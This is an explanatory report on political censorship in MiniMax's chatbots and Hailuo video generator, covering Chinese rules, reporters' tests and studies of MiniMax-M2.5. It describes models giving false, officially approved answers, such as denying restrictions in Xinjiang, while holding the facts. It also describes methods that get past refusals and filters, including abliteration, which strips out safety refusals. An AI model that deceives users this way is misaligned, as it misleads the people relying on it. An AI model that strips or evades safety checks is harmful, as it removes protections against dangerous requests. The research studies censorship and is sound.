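# Political content filtering in MiniMax's chat models and Hailuo video generator

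## MiniMax, its products and the Chinese rules on AI content

MiniMax is an artificial intelligence company based in Shanghai. It makes chat models, a video generator (Hailuo) and companion apps in which people talk to invented characters. Chinese rules forbid companies that offer AI to the public from generating certain political content, and MiniMax's products sometimes refuse, distort or block subjects that Chinese officials treat as sensitive. Some of this filtering, such as Hailuo's block on images of Xi Jinping, also affects users outside China.

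How much political filtering users encounter depends on the product and on who runs it. Many of MiniMax's chat models have open weights, meaning that the company publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Most people instead use a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's servers and they reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs). A hosted model can behave differently from the downloaded version, because a company can add checks on its servers that are not part of the download.

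### The company and its products

MiniMax began work in January 2022 and listed its shares in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. In the listing document, MiniMax described its products as of late 2025. The main chat models were M1, released in June 2025 with open weights, and M2, released that October and built mainly for coding and for agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). The Hailuo video generator dates from August 2024. The companion app is called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. MiniMax also offers an assistant app under its own name, an audio generator, and the Open Platform, through which developers pay to use the models in their own products. MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* page now names M3 as its general-purpose model.

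MiniMax's chat assistant brought in only 1.4% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, while Talkie and Xingye together brought in 35%, Hailuo 33%, and the Open Platform and other services for companies 29%. By the end of September 2025, Hailuo had drawn about 42 million users, roughly twice as many as the assistant. Tests of the chatbot and the video generator therefore cover quite different parts of MiniMax's business.

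MiniMax is subject to Chinese content rules but earns most of its revenue from customers outside mainland China, for whom those rules were not written. Of the US$53.4 million it earned in those nine months, US$14.4 million came from the mainland and about 73% from elsewhere. Two years earlier, 81% of a much smaller revenue came from the mainland. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of US$79 million for the whole of 2025, more than 70% of it international. These shares are slightly imprecise because MiniMax sorts app revenue by the user's billing address but Open Platform revenue by the place where the customer is incorporated, so a Chinese firm that buys through a Singapore subsidiary counts as Singaporean.

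### What the rules require

China regulated AI-generated content before chatbots became popular there. The first rules cover "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, describes the main duties. Companies must label AI-generated content and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The filing must include the company's security monitoring policies and emergency plans.

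The next rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), matter most for chat models. Seven government bodies issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The law firm Han Kun (2023) judged the final text more tolerant of immature services than the regulator's April draft, with more weight on encouraging the technology. This tolerance is limited for political content.

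Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to "uphold the core socialist values" and bars them from generating content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, encourages separatism, endangers national security or harms the country's image. It also bars material that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

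The political categories in Article 4 are broad. The article does not mention the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Taiwan or Xi Jinping, so each company has to decide which questions the categories cover. The Measures give a provider the legal responsibilities of a content producer, so a company cannot simply blame the user if its chatbot writes something forbidden. This gives companies good reason to interpret the categories broadly.

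Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba were among the first to get approval, in August 2023, and 188 providers had approval by 2024, according to Ablove and colleagues. They also cite reports that the authorities ordered two sites to close in July 2023 for offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements.

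A technical standard, rather than the Measures themselves, sets out how an assessor should decide whether a model is safe enough. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published the first version, TC260-003, in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since replaced it. The part that bears on political questions requires the company to prepare one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, then test the model on a sample from each. The standard sets a minimum refusal rate for the first bank and a maximum for the second.

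Suppose a company takes 100 questions from each bank and gives them to a model that refuses anything touching on the Communist Party, the Chinese state or modern Chinese history. The model passes the first half because it refuses all 100 questions it should refuse. But it fails the test because it also refuses most of the second bank's ordinary questions about China's institutions and past. A model that answered all 200 questions would also fail, because it would answer the 100 it should refuse.

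To pass, a model has to distinguish between similar questions. For example, it should be able to explain what the National People's Congress is but decline to help someone call for its abolition. This probably gives companies less reason to make their models refuse every sensitive question, and more reason to train them to answer many of these questions in terms the government would accept. A count of refusals will miss this kind of censorship, where an answer repeats the official position or leaves out the central fact.

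### Whether the rules follow a model abroad

Article 2 applies the Measures to services provided to the public in mainland China, so a service that only foreigners can use falls outside them. Chambers' legal guide *Navigating the Legal Requirements of Generative Artificial Intelligence in China* likewise treats research, development and use of generative AI as out of scope as long as they do not serve the domestic public. On that reading, the Measures cover Xingye but not Talkie.

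Downloaded weights are an even clearer case, because when someone in Berlin runs M2 on their own hardware, MiniMax is not providing them with a service and nobody is serving the public in China. If a company in Shenzhen built a public chatbot on the same weights, it would be the provider and would have to meet the rules.

Hailuo is harder to classify because MiniMax sells it under the same name in China and abroad. In June 2025 the company moved the web addresses hailuoai.com and xingyeai.com to two affiliated Chinese firms, which hold the licences that Chinese law requires for internet information services. Subsidiaries in Singapore operate AI products and the Open Platform. A report that "Hailuo" blocked something is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which site or app the tester used.

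Cost is probably a large part of why MiniMax filters content where the Measures do not require it. The company spent US$180 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue, and much of that spending went on computing for training. Once it has trained a model that Chinese regulators will accept, it has little reason to pay for another that answers foreign users' questions about Tiananmen. Any censorship in the model's weights is therefore present wherever those weights are used.

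Chinese authorities also have power over MiniMax regardless of Article 2, because substantially all of its operations are in China and almost all of its directors and officers live there. A video made on a server in Singapore can still embarrass the Chinese leadership, and people can repost it in China within minutes. No public evidence shows that officials have pressured MiniMax over its foreign products, so this is only a plausible motive for filtering them.

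Some filtering abroad may have nothing to do with the Chinese government, though. Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in some countries for about two months from December 2024. It gave no reason, and MiniMax adjusted the app's features in the meantime. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over Hailuo videos of their characters. MiniMax might well want to restrict famous faces in general to avoid more problems like these. If Hailuo refuses to depict a Chinese politician, it is useful to check whether it also refuses to depict an American or Russian one.

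MiniMax describes its filtering only briefly. In its warnings to investors before the listing, the company noted that internet rules prohibit content that breaks the law, harms the public interest or "impairs the national dignity of certain countries", as well as obscene, fraudulent and violent material. It said that it takes measures to identify and restrict prohibited content but could not guarantee catching everything in time. It also warned that authorities might require it to discontinue or restrict features, and that investigations and penalties over what users generate could be expensive. In these warnings, MiniMax did not name any political subject or explain whether the restrictions are built into the models or applied separately.

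### Where the filtering can sit

What users can do about censorship depends largely on whether it comes from the model itself or from a service filter. During training, developers reward certain answers and penalise others, which can teach the model to refuse a question, talk around it or give a false account. This trained-in censorship is stored in the weights, so it remains when someone runs the model at home. A service filter runs outside the model and blocks certain text that the user types or the model writes. Downloading the weights doesn't include this filter.

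Ablove and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, argue that Chinese companies can hardly do without the second kind. Training data is too vast to clean completely, and models sometimes generate false information. Trained-in refusals are also unreliable, since the same question can get different answers on different days and users have found many ways to get around them. Avoiding forbidden answers most of the time is not enough when the law holds the provider responsible for each one.

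The researchers looked for these filters in five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They did not test MiniMax, so the results only show what was normal among its competitors in March 2025. Working with three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed each version into each service's website five times, opening a new chat each time, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service.

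The researchers also decrypted the traffic between the website and their own browser. This let them compare what the company's server sent with what appeared on the screen, and see at which point blocking occurred. They found blocking at three stages.

The earliest filtering happens at input, where the service checks the question and can block it before the model writes anything. Four of the five services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage in both forms of Chinese, and also "What does 'May 35th' mean?", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the crackdown. In DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, any question blocked at input was blocked there on all five attempts.

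All five services could search the web before answering. Three of them (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi) sometimes fetched the results and then blocked the reply before the first word. Baidu-Chat could also stop partway through the search.

Lastly, a service can filter the model's output. Chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and a filter can check the text as it streams and block it late in the process. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China is, its server sent an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a warning about inappropriate content instead. With DeepSeek and Qwen, nearly the whole answer had often reached the user's computer by the time the filter removed it from view. Output blocks were also inconsistent, because they depend on how the model words its reply. Of 349 questions that triggered an output block, only 29 triggered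 one on all five attempts. A reporter who gets an answer from a chatbot once therefore can't conclude that the service allows the question.

The services differed greatly. The table gives the number of questions, out of 80 in each language, that each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
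| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five companies have the same regulator, yet Baidu-Chat blocked well over ten times as many questions as Doubao. The rules alone therefore do not predict how a company's filter will behave, and other companies' filters are not a safe guide to MiniMax's. Doubao's low figures do not show that it is an open service. Those figures count only blocks imposed from outside the model, and a service has less need to block a question if its model has learned to evade it.

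The effects of language are hard to explain. Every service blocked somewhat less in English overall, but the input filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked largely different questions in English than in Chinese. Qwen rejected two of the three questions about disputed territory when asked in English, but more often than not answered the same two in full in Chinese.

Users often cannot tell from the screen whether the service or the model censored an answer. DeepSeek's input blocks came with no warning, and distinguishing them from the model's refusals required inspecting the network traffic. Doubao displayed its blocks as normal replies. Any test of MiniMax through its website or apps has the same problem. MiniMax's API gives testers slightly more information because it can flag sensitive content separately from the answer. The surest method is to download the weights and question the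 model outside the service, which is possible for M1 and M2.

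## 2024 and 2025: reporters test Hailuo and the M1 chatbot

The earliest public evidence about political filtering in MiniMax's products comes from reporters who tried them soon after release. Video-01, the first model behind Hailuo, came out around the start of September 2024. It turned a written prompt into a clip of up to six seconds, and anyone could use it free at hailuoai.com after registering a mobile number. Foreign numbers worked too, though Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese chat services commonly accept numbers from only a few countries, sometimes only from mainland China. ETCentric's *Hailuo AI* (2024) reported that people outside China could use Hailuo but not Jimeng, ByteDance's rival video generator.

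The Decoder's *Video-01 AI video generator from MiniMax is the latest Sora challenger* reported that Hailuo would generate videos of famous people, including politicians such as Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, but blocked pornographic and other explicit scenes. Hailuo therefore had a working filter from the start. The article mentions no attempt to depict Xi Jinping or any other Chinese politician, so it doesn't show whether Hailuo treated Chinese and foreign politicians differently.

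Other early coverage is also consistent with a fairly permissive tool. Osawa, in *Chinese Apps Notch Early Wins in AI Video*, described Hailuo clips of the celebrity chef Gordon Ramsay wrecking a kitchen, which spread widely on American social media. KrASIA, in *MiniMax’s Hailuo AI text-to-video generator*, got similar results when it asked Hailuo in English and Chinese for a kitten eating lunch, but none of its prompts touched on politics.

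### What the terms of use forbade

Before using Video-01, people had to accept terms that prohibited illegal content. According to The Decoder, MiniMax also warned them not to spread rumours, violate privacy or share illegal information. These terms are broad enough to cover almost any realistic video of a politician. A fake clip of a president resigning could count as a rumour in most countries, and a privacy clause could apply to anyone's face. We therefore can't infer much from the terms about what the filter blocked, and Hailuo made the Trump and Putin videos while they were in force.

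MiniMax gave software developers in mainland China more specific rules. Its *最终用户许可协议（EULA）*, an undated licence agreement for its Open Platform, forbids customers to use the service to oppose the basic principles of the constitution, subvert state power, undermine national unity or harm the country's "honour and interests". It also bans insults, defamation and rumours that disturb social order. These rules name no leader or event, and much of their wording is standard in Chinese internet agreements.

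The agreement requires customers to use the service within mainland China, excluding Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so it does not govern foreign users of the Hailuo website. But it shows how MiniMax passes its legal risk on to developers. MiniMax can decide for itself that a customer has broken the rules, order the customer to delete material, cut off the service and keep any money paid in advance. A developer who builds a video app on MiniMax's models therefore has good reason to add another filter. If that app rejects a picture of Xi, the rejection could come from the developer's filter, MiniMax's servers or the model.

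### Uploaded pictures of Xi and Tiananmen Square

At launch, Hailuo accepted only text. Image uploads were working by 10 October 2024, when Dataconomy's *Hailuo AI generates videos from images and does it well* (2024) used an uploaded image to make a short clip. Users could then put a politician in a video by uploading a photograph for the model to animate, without naming the person.

TechCrunch, an American technology news site, tested Hailuo in April 2025 and found that it rejected images of Xi Jinping but accepted images of Tiananmen Square. The rejection of Xi images is the clearest evidence from the period that Hailuo blocked a politically sensitive subject, but it concerns only one person.

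Tiananmen Square is a landmark in central Beijing, and Chinese media publish pictures of it all the time, so a filter that let these pictures through might still block photographs of the 1989 crackdown. To find out, a tester would have to upload images of the protests, the soldiers or "Tank Man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks.

TechCrunch's result for Tank Man came from the hosted version of Magi-1, an open-weights video model that the Chinese startup Sand AI had just released. The service rejected images of Xi, Tank Man, the Taiwanese flag and symbols of the Hong Kong protests. Sand AI blocked a much wider range of subjects than the test of Hailuo revealed. Both companies are subject to the Interim Measures, so the difference probably reflects how each chose to apply them, much as the chat services differed in the number of questions they blocked.

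TechCrunch had found a different pattern in July 2024 with Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. As Digital Trends relayed, Kling refused prompts such as "Democracy in China" and a request to show Xi walking down the street. It did animate an uploaded portrait of Xi if the prompt didn't name him.

### What name filters and image filters miss

Kling's behaviour makes sense if the service checked only the text. The simplest prompt filters compare what the user types with a list of banned words, while more elaborate ones look for combinations. Ablove and colleagues summarise earlier research on the messaging app WeChat, which found that words that were harmless separately could trigger a block when they appeared together. A company can also use a small model to classify prompts by topic, which helps catch misspellings and nicknames.

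None of these methods can identify Xi if the prompt asks for "this man giving a speech" and only the photograph shows who he is, because text filters don't examine images. Text filters can also block too much. One that rejects every prompt containing "Xi Jinping" will reject requests for ordinary news illustrations as well as mocking ones.

An image filter checks the upload instead. It can compare a face with stored examples of particular people, compare the whole picture with known photographs, or use a classifier (a model trained to sort images into categories) to find things like flags. Face matching may miss Xi in a cartoon or from behind. Comparison with known photographs works well for the famous picture of Tank Man but poorly for a new drawing of the same scene, and a flag classifier would miss both.

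Hailuo seems to use face matching or a short list of forbidden people, because it blocked a person but accepted a place. Sand AI's filter seems broader, since the images it blocked included a flag and protest symbols. These are only inferences from what got through, and neither company has explained its filter.

An image filter on uploads also doesn't catch a user who types a name instead of uploading a picture. TechCrunch's uploads therefore don't show whether Hailuo would have made a video of Xi from a written prompt in April 2025. To cover both routes, a company has to check both the text and the image, or check the finished video. Checking the video catches more, but the company has already paid to generate any video it rejects.

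The order of the checks also matters to users. VideoGen's *Are your AI video models compliant?* describes ByteDance's video service as rejecting images of real human faces at a separate stage, before it processes the prompt. In that case, rewording the prompt doesn't help. VideoGen sells a competing product and had moved it off ByteDance's model, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. But the order it describes is sensible, because scanning an image takes much less computation than generating a video.

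### What the block on Xi's face shows about motive

Hailuo's rejection of Xi's picture could come from a political filter or from a broader restriction on famous faces. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), a set of safety tests for video generators that was public before TechCrunch ran its test, has separate categories for public figures and political sensitivity. A photograph of Xi fits both, so it is a poor test of which restriction Hailuo applied.

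Companies have many ordinary reasons to restrict faces. VideoGen describes ByteDance's ban as covering any real person, not just politicians. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that ByteDance later added further safeguards to its video platform after a dispute with the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group. When MiniMax limited the licence for its later H3 video model in several countries, a company representative also cited rules on images of people and on copyright, according to 박 (2026), in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*.

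The Trump and Putin videos and the Ramsay clips are evidence against a general ban on famous people in Hailuo, since such a ban should have blocked them. But The Decoder made its videos from text, about seven months before TechCrunch's test. MiniMax could have introduced a broad rule on faces in the meantime, or applied one only to uploads.

A better test would be to upload similar portraits of Xi, Trump, Putin and an unknown person from the same account on the same day, repeating each upload several times. If only Xi's picture failed every time, a general rule about real faces could not explain that pattern. TechCrunch's published results do not include such a comparison.

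Even that result would not show that Chinese officials had asked for the block. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* describes a similar imbalance at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts downloadable AI models. It removed two models that imitated Xi's singing voice, one of them named after Winnie the Pooh, a common online joke about Xi. Companies based outside China therefore sometimes give Xi special treatment too, and the treatment alone does not reveal the reason. For MiniMax, I think the most likely explanation is still that a company based in Shanghai sees far more danger in a fake video of Xi than in one of Trump.

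### The M1 chatbot: website or model?

There is even less evidence on MiniMax's chatbots from this period. Decrypt, a technology news site, tried the M1 chatbot in June 2025, the month MiniMax released the model, and got rather tame replies. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how chatbots discuss Taiwan, has useful terms for such replies. It calls a complete refusal "hard" censorship and an evasive or deflecting answer "soft" censorship.

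Bland replies are weak evidence of what kind of caution a developer trained into a chatbot, because training it to be careful about sex or crime can make it sound just as bland as training it to avoid politics. Telling the two apart requires a comparison, such as asking about a massacre in China and then, in the same words, about one elsewhere.

Testing in a chat window also can't show whether the website or the model is responsible for a response. Besides filtering, a website can add hidden instructions before the user's question, telling the model to avoid certain subjects. A downloaded copy of M1 would answer without these instructions.

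Research on other Chinese models shows that either can be the source. DeepSeek's R1 avoided political questions in several languages, and smaller models trained on its answers learned to do the same, which points to the model itself. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, also put 10,030 sensitive prompts to QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and counted only 13 clear refusals, most of them about the Tiananmen crackdown.

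Alibaba's Qwen website, by contrast, blocked a sizable share of the questions that Ablove and colleagues asked. The two studies used different questions and different Qwen models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a company's website can filter strictly even when the underlying model seldom refuses. M1 might have followed either pattern.

The QwQ result also shows how misleading a handful of questions can be. Someone who picked ten of those 10,030 prompts at random would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing a clear refusal. Starting with Tiananmen, as reporters understandably tend to, would have made a refusal much more likely and might have led them to conclude that the model refused political questions in general.

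*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how chatbots answered questions about political figures from different countries. Chinese companies' models refused to answer questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others. The Hailuo tests lacked this kind of comparison. Refusals also need careful reading, because some of the answers the paper counted as refusals came from models that said they did not know the person.

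Testing in Chinese would help, but it might not reveal the strictest behaviour, since Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic in the same study. No dated political test of MiniMax's chat apps in Chinese seems to have appeared in 2024 or 2025, nor one of Hailuo 02, the video model that followed in 2025.

The reporters' results can also become outdated quickly, because MiniMax can change its hosted services. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) reserves the right to add, modify or remove features at any time, subject to the terms for each product. Hailuo might have accepted an upload in May 2025 that it had rejected a month earlier, with no public record of the change. The M1 weights that people downloaded in June 2025 have stayed the same, so anyone can still test that model.

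## Early 2026: researchers measure censorship in MiniMax-M2.5

Reporters had only sampled the M1 chatbot's replies. In March 2026, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues published *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, for which they collected 900 ordinary answers from a later model, M2.5. MiniMax had released M2.5 with open weights earlier that year.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how to get truthful answers from a model that gives false ones even though it has the facts. Earlier studies had trained models to deceive and then tried to catch them, but such models may behave quite differently from ones that people actually use. The researchers instead studied Chinese chat models, which were already in public use and gave false answers. Most of the experiments used two fairly small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. At the end, the researchers tested M2.5,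 DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to check whether the best methods also worked on stronger models.

### How the researchers built the test

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, 960 in all. The topics were the Tiananmen crackdown, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet, the Dalai Lama, Xinjiang, the Uyghurs, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, the dissident Liu Xiaobo, Xi Jinping, Covid and the Great Leap Forward (Mao's industrial campaign, which ended in famine). They asked for mostly indirect wording because a model may refuse anything that names a sensitive subject outright.

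Qwen3-32B then answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy, giving false answers close to 0 and refusals 50. The researchers kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions, with no more than ten from any topic. This favoured questions that drew false answers over questions that drew refusals. The researchers used ten of the 100 to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

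To grade the answers, the researchers needed a list of facts for each question. They had GPT-4.1-mini, which discusses these subjects freely, answer each question 20 times. They split its answers into single claims, merged duplicates, and kept a claim only if it appeared at least three times and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This left more than 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question. For example, the facts for a question about why police detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008 include his part in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

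M2.5 answered each of the 90 questions ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. Gemini counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no information about the subject. It scored the other answers for honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and checked whether they stated, left out or contradicted each reference fact.

### Falsehoods outnumbered refusals

The table shows how the three large models did when the researchers simply asked the questions. It includes GPT-4.1-mini for comparison, though that model has an unfair advantage because the reference facts came from its answers.

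| Model | Honesty score (0–100) | Reference facts mentioned | Answers contradicting a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 24.5% | 43.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

About 20 of every 100 answers from M2.5 were refusals, and 44 contradicted at least one fact. A tester who counted only refusals would have passed the other 80 answers, more than half of which contained a falsehood. Many of the rest must have left out a lot, because the average answer included only a quarter of the reference facts. Refusals alone can't explain the low honesty score, because the other answers would average only about 33 even if every refusal scored zero.

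Ranking the models by refusal count would also give the wrong order, because DeepSeek-R1 refused least often of the three Chinese models but had by far the lowest honesty score.

One of the published examples asks what restrictions on Islamic practice people have reported in Xinjiang. In its ordinary answers, M2.5 wrote that the authorities fully guarantee religious freedom there and that Muslims pray, fast and go on pilgrimage as normal. One answer began by correcting the question, claiming that no such restrictions exist. None of these answers was a refusal, and each got an honesty score of 10. The Chinese testing standard encourages approved answers like these in place of refusals.

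The balance between falsehoods and refusals may be different in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examined four Chinese models and found that they deflected in 23% of their Chinese-language political answers but only 2% of their English ones. Deflecting included sending the user to official channels or qualifying an answer so heavily that it was little help. The figures pool the four models and give no separate rate for MiniMax, but they suggest that counting refusals would miss even more censorship in Chinese than in English, the language of the M2.5 examples.

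### Unrelated examples brought out the facts

A model could give a false answer about Xinjiang because its training data lacked the facts. Chinese censors have removed so much from the Chinese internet that a model trained on its text might never have learned some of them. To rule this out, the researchers needed M2.5 to produce the facts without being told them.

The researchers used few-shot prompting, which places example questions and answers before the new question so that the model continues the pattern. The examples were 16 truthful answers that M2.5 itself had given to questions from TruthfulQA, a standard test built around common misconceptions. None of the examples related to the censored topics.

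M2.5's honesty score rose from 26.9 to 74.6. The average answer included 61.8% of the reference facts, up from 24.5%. The share of answers that contradicted a fact fell from 43.9% to 17.7%, and refusals fell from 19.6% to 9.6%. When asked again about Xinjiang, M2.5 listed limits on Ramadan fasting, group prayer, headscarves and religious teaching, and one such answer scored 100.

Most of this gain came from better answers rather than fewer refusals. The average rose by almost 48 points. Refusals fell by ten percentage points, which would have raised the average by only about ten points even if perfect answers had replaced all of those refusals.

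The researchers also tried plain text completion. A chat model normally receives a conversation with markers that separate the user's words from its own. Without these markers, it continues whatever document it is given, as it did early in training. The researchers gave the model a document that presented a censored answer and then introduced a more factual one, which the model had to write.

To compare the methods, the researchers also pooled the ten answers to each question. They counted a fact as surfaced if more answers stated it than contradicted it. The table gives the results for M2.5.

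| Method | Facts surfaced | Facts contradicted | Facts never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 41.3% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 87.4% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Plain text completion | 91.7% | 2.2% | 6.1% |

A user who asks M2.5 an ordinary question ten times therefore gets more of the facts than one who asks once, but many of the answers contradict each other, and the user has no way to tell which to believe.

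The extra facts must have come from M2.5's weights, because neither method supplied them. A model could hardly guess nine-tenths of 1,500 names, dates and events from the wording of the questions, although the wording can contain hints. For example, a question about reported restrictions implies that there were some. M2.5 may not have learned the 6% of facts that never appeared.

M2.5's text completions often ran past the answer and made up more questions that a Chinese chatbot would censor, according to the online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Many of these closely resembled questions in the test. The weights therefore seem to hold information about which subjects are off limits as well as about the subjects themselves.

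It is less clear why few-shot prompting works. In experiments on Qwen3-32B, honesty also improved when the examples were random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that developers may train the censorship mainly on single questions, so it weakens in longer conversations. But adding more examples didn't help, and the benefit shrank beyond 16. The method was also less effective on Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty score reached only 50.5, even though its ordinary results were almost identical to M2.5's.

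### What fine-tuning and abliteration change

Few-shot prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. People who download a model can also change its weights. The researchers tried two ways of doing this, but only on the smaller Qwen models, because M2.5 was too large for them to modify. The study therefore doesn't show how well either method would work on a MiniMax model.

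Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These examples taught general honesty, not the censored topics. In many of them, the assistant gave an answer, sometimes a deceptive one, and then truthfully assessed whether it had been honest. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two models, fine-tuning raised the share of facts mentioned across ten answers from 26% to 73%, more than any other method. Qwen3-32B improved much less.

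Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped, which makes the cause harder to identify. The benefit disappeared when the researchers had a DeepSeek model rewrite the answers in that data. The original answers may have carried some political assumptions from their non-Chinese source, in which case fine-tuning did more than uncover what the model had already learned.

To remove a model's refusals by abliteration, researchers compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the signal that goes with refusing, and remove that signal from the weights. Because they find the signal using harmful requests, abliterating a model so that it will discuss Tiananmen also removes much of its other safety training and weakens its refusals of dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons.

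Abliteration also doesn't guarantee true answers. In Qwen3-32B, it cut refusals from 6.4% to 0.8%, and answers that contradicted a fact fell from 36.6% to 23.4%. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but answers that contradicted a fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. The smaller model mostly seems to have given more false answers in place of refusals. A MiniMax model advertised as "uncensored" because it never refuses could have the same problem.

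Copies of the same modified model can also behave differently. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove Chinese censorship. They got the model to name sensitive subjects, tested whether it refused requests about each one, and used the refused subjects to find more, instead of relying on a fixed list of questions. They tested both the full-precision model and an 8-bit copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory.

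The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision model did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision model during development but was running a compressed one in its paid service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Rager and colleagues did not test any MiniMax model, but their finding matters for anyone who runs one at home. People often compress large models to fit their hardware, and test results for the original weights might not hold for the compressed copy.

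### How far the M2.5 result reaches

M2.5 scored 26.9 for honesty on 90 questions that the researchers had picked because another model answered them badly. The score can't be generalized to all questions about China, or to other subjects. The choice of questions also affects the mix of failures. The researchers note that they could easily have chosen questions that models always refuse, which would have produced very different results.

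The selection of questions is a weaker objection to M2.5's result than it might seem, because the researchers chose them based on Qwen3-32B's mistakes, and Qwen3-32B still had an honesty score of about 42, well above M2.5's.

The reference facts also have problems, because American companies' models both produced and checked them. If GPT-4.1-mini repeated an error or left out something important, the grading would reflect that, and an accurate answer that included different facts would score poorly for completeness. This could easily move a score by several points, but it probably can't explain the gap between 26.9 and 74.6, because both scores were based on the same facts and the same grader.

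The service the researchers used to reach M2.5, which they do not name, may also have affected the answers to an unknown extent. They could not load the model on their own hardware, so they presumably used a company's API. That company might have added a filter or hidden instructions, or run a compressed copy of the model.

A filter probably doesn't explain the main result, because filters usually delete text or replace it with a stock notice, while M2.5 wrote whole paragraphs defending official policy. Few-shot prompting also produced detailed answers on the same subjects, which a filter for those subjects should have blocked. Hidden instructions are harder to rule out, but trained-in censorship is still the most natural explanation. Someone with enough computing power could confirm it by repeating the test on the downloaded weights.

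### Studies of other Chinese models

Larger studies of Chinese chatbots help to show whether M2.5 is unusual, though they provide little direct evidence about MiniMax. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. In Chinese, their refusal rates ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, while no model from outside China exceeded 3%.

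Pan and Xu also used 30 less sensitive questions about China to check whether the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious in general. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on these questions. Pan and Xu still caution that this kind of comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

They also looked at answers that were completely wrong, which made up about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese. Some disputed the question, some left out the key information and some invented facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. M2.5's claim that the Xinjiang question contained an error is an example of disputing the question.

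Two benchmarks cover narrower ground, and it is unclear whether either included a MiniMax model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, reports both complete refusals and evasive answers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether 19 models will help with political influence campaigns. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. To test whether this meant they were safer, the researchers added 50 claims that criticise China but have a factual basis, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Ten of the models treated these much like other political claims. The researchers concluded that censorship accounted for part of the apparent caution of two Chinese companies' models.

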